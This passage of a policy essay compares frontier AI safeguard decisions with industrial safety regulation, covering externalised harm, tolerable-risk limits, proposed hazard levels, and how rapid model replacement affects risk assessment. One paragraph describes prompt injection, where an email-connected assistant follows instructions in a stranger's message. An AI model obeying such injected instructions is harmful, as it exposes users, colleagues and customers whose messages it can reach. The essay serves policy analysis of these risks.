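A company may choose too little protection when most of the harm would fall on others. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost a developer $2 million a year in lost sales and prevent $10 million a year in expected harm, $9.5 million of which would fall on other people. The safeguard would save the developer only $500,000 a year of its own money. A developer that counted only its own losses would leave it out, although society would gain a net $8 million a year.

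Industrial owners impose risks on others too, as the sewage spill in Australia and the attack on the Polish heat plant show, but regulators have long required them to take outsiders into account. In its 2001 guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and at a tenth of that, 1 in 10,000 a year, for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk.

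Language models have no comparable limit. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies are "deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, federal agencies would define hazard levels for models, each with required safeguards, much as they do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance, and companies that concealed known risks would face penalties.

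Hazard levels would have helped in June, because Anthropic and the government would have had a rule to argue about. But they would be harder to set than the safety executive's limits, because a regulator can estimate deaths per year in a chemical plant from decades of accidents, while the chance that a jailbreak contributes to a disaster is mostly guesswork. A rule that a developer must adopt any safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate may be easier to apply, since it doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the total risk. FAR.AI's proposal for minimum safeguards is similar. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents it as a shared minimum made up entirely of defences that other developers already run, and a company would struggle to argue that a protection its competitors use every day is impracticable.

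Prompt injection is closer to the industrial case. Someone who connects an assistant to their mailbox chooses the convenience and bears much of the damage if the assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email, so they can reasonably accept some of the risk. But they first need to know what the assistant can access, and they cannot accept the risk for the colleagues and customers whose messages are also in the mailbox.

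### Months instead of decades

Industrial equipment often stays in use for more than a decade, while developers release new leading language models every few months. This shorter life seems to make a flaw easier to accept. If a component has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious incident, the chance is about 11% over 12 years but about 0.5% over six months. Developers can also improve the safety training each time they replace a model, a regular opportunity that the owner of an industrial controller doesn't have.

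The calculation is misleading if each new model has the same weakness. Twenty-four successive models, each in service for six months, expose the public to the flaw for 12 years, as long as one pump controller does. Replacing a pump controller doesn't raise the stakes, but each new model may, because a more capable model can give more dangerous help to someone who jailbreaks it.

Fast replacement also makes evidence go out of date quickly. The plant manager's signature can remain valid for a year because the controller will be the same next year. An assessment of a model's safeguards may describe a model the developer has already replaced, and a jailbreak's severity rating can change when a competitor releases a new model, as the Log4Shell example shows. At every release, and whenever someone finds a serious new jailbreak, a developer should therefore review the risks it has accepted, even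 if it did so recently.

Some copies of a model stay in use after its successor is released. A company may keep running an older version because it has tested its product with that version and does not want to repeat the tests. Industrial plants delay patches for the same reason. Someone who releases an open-weight model accepts its flaws indefinitely.
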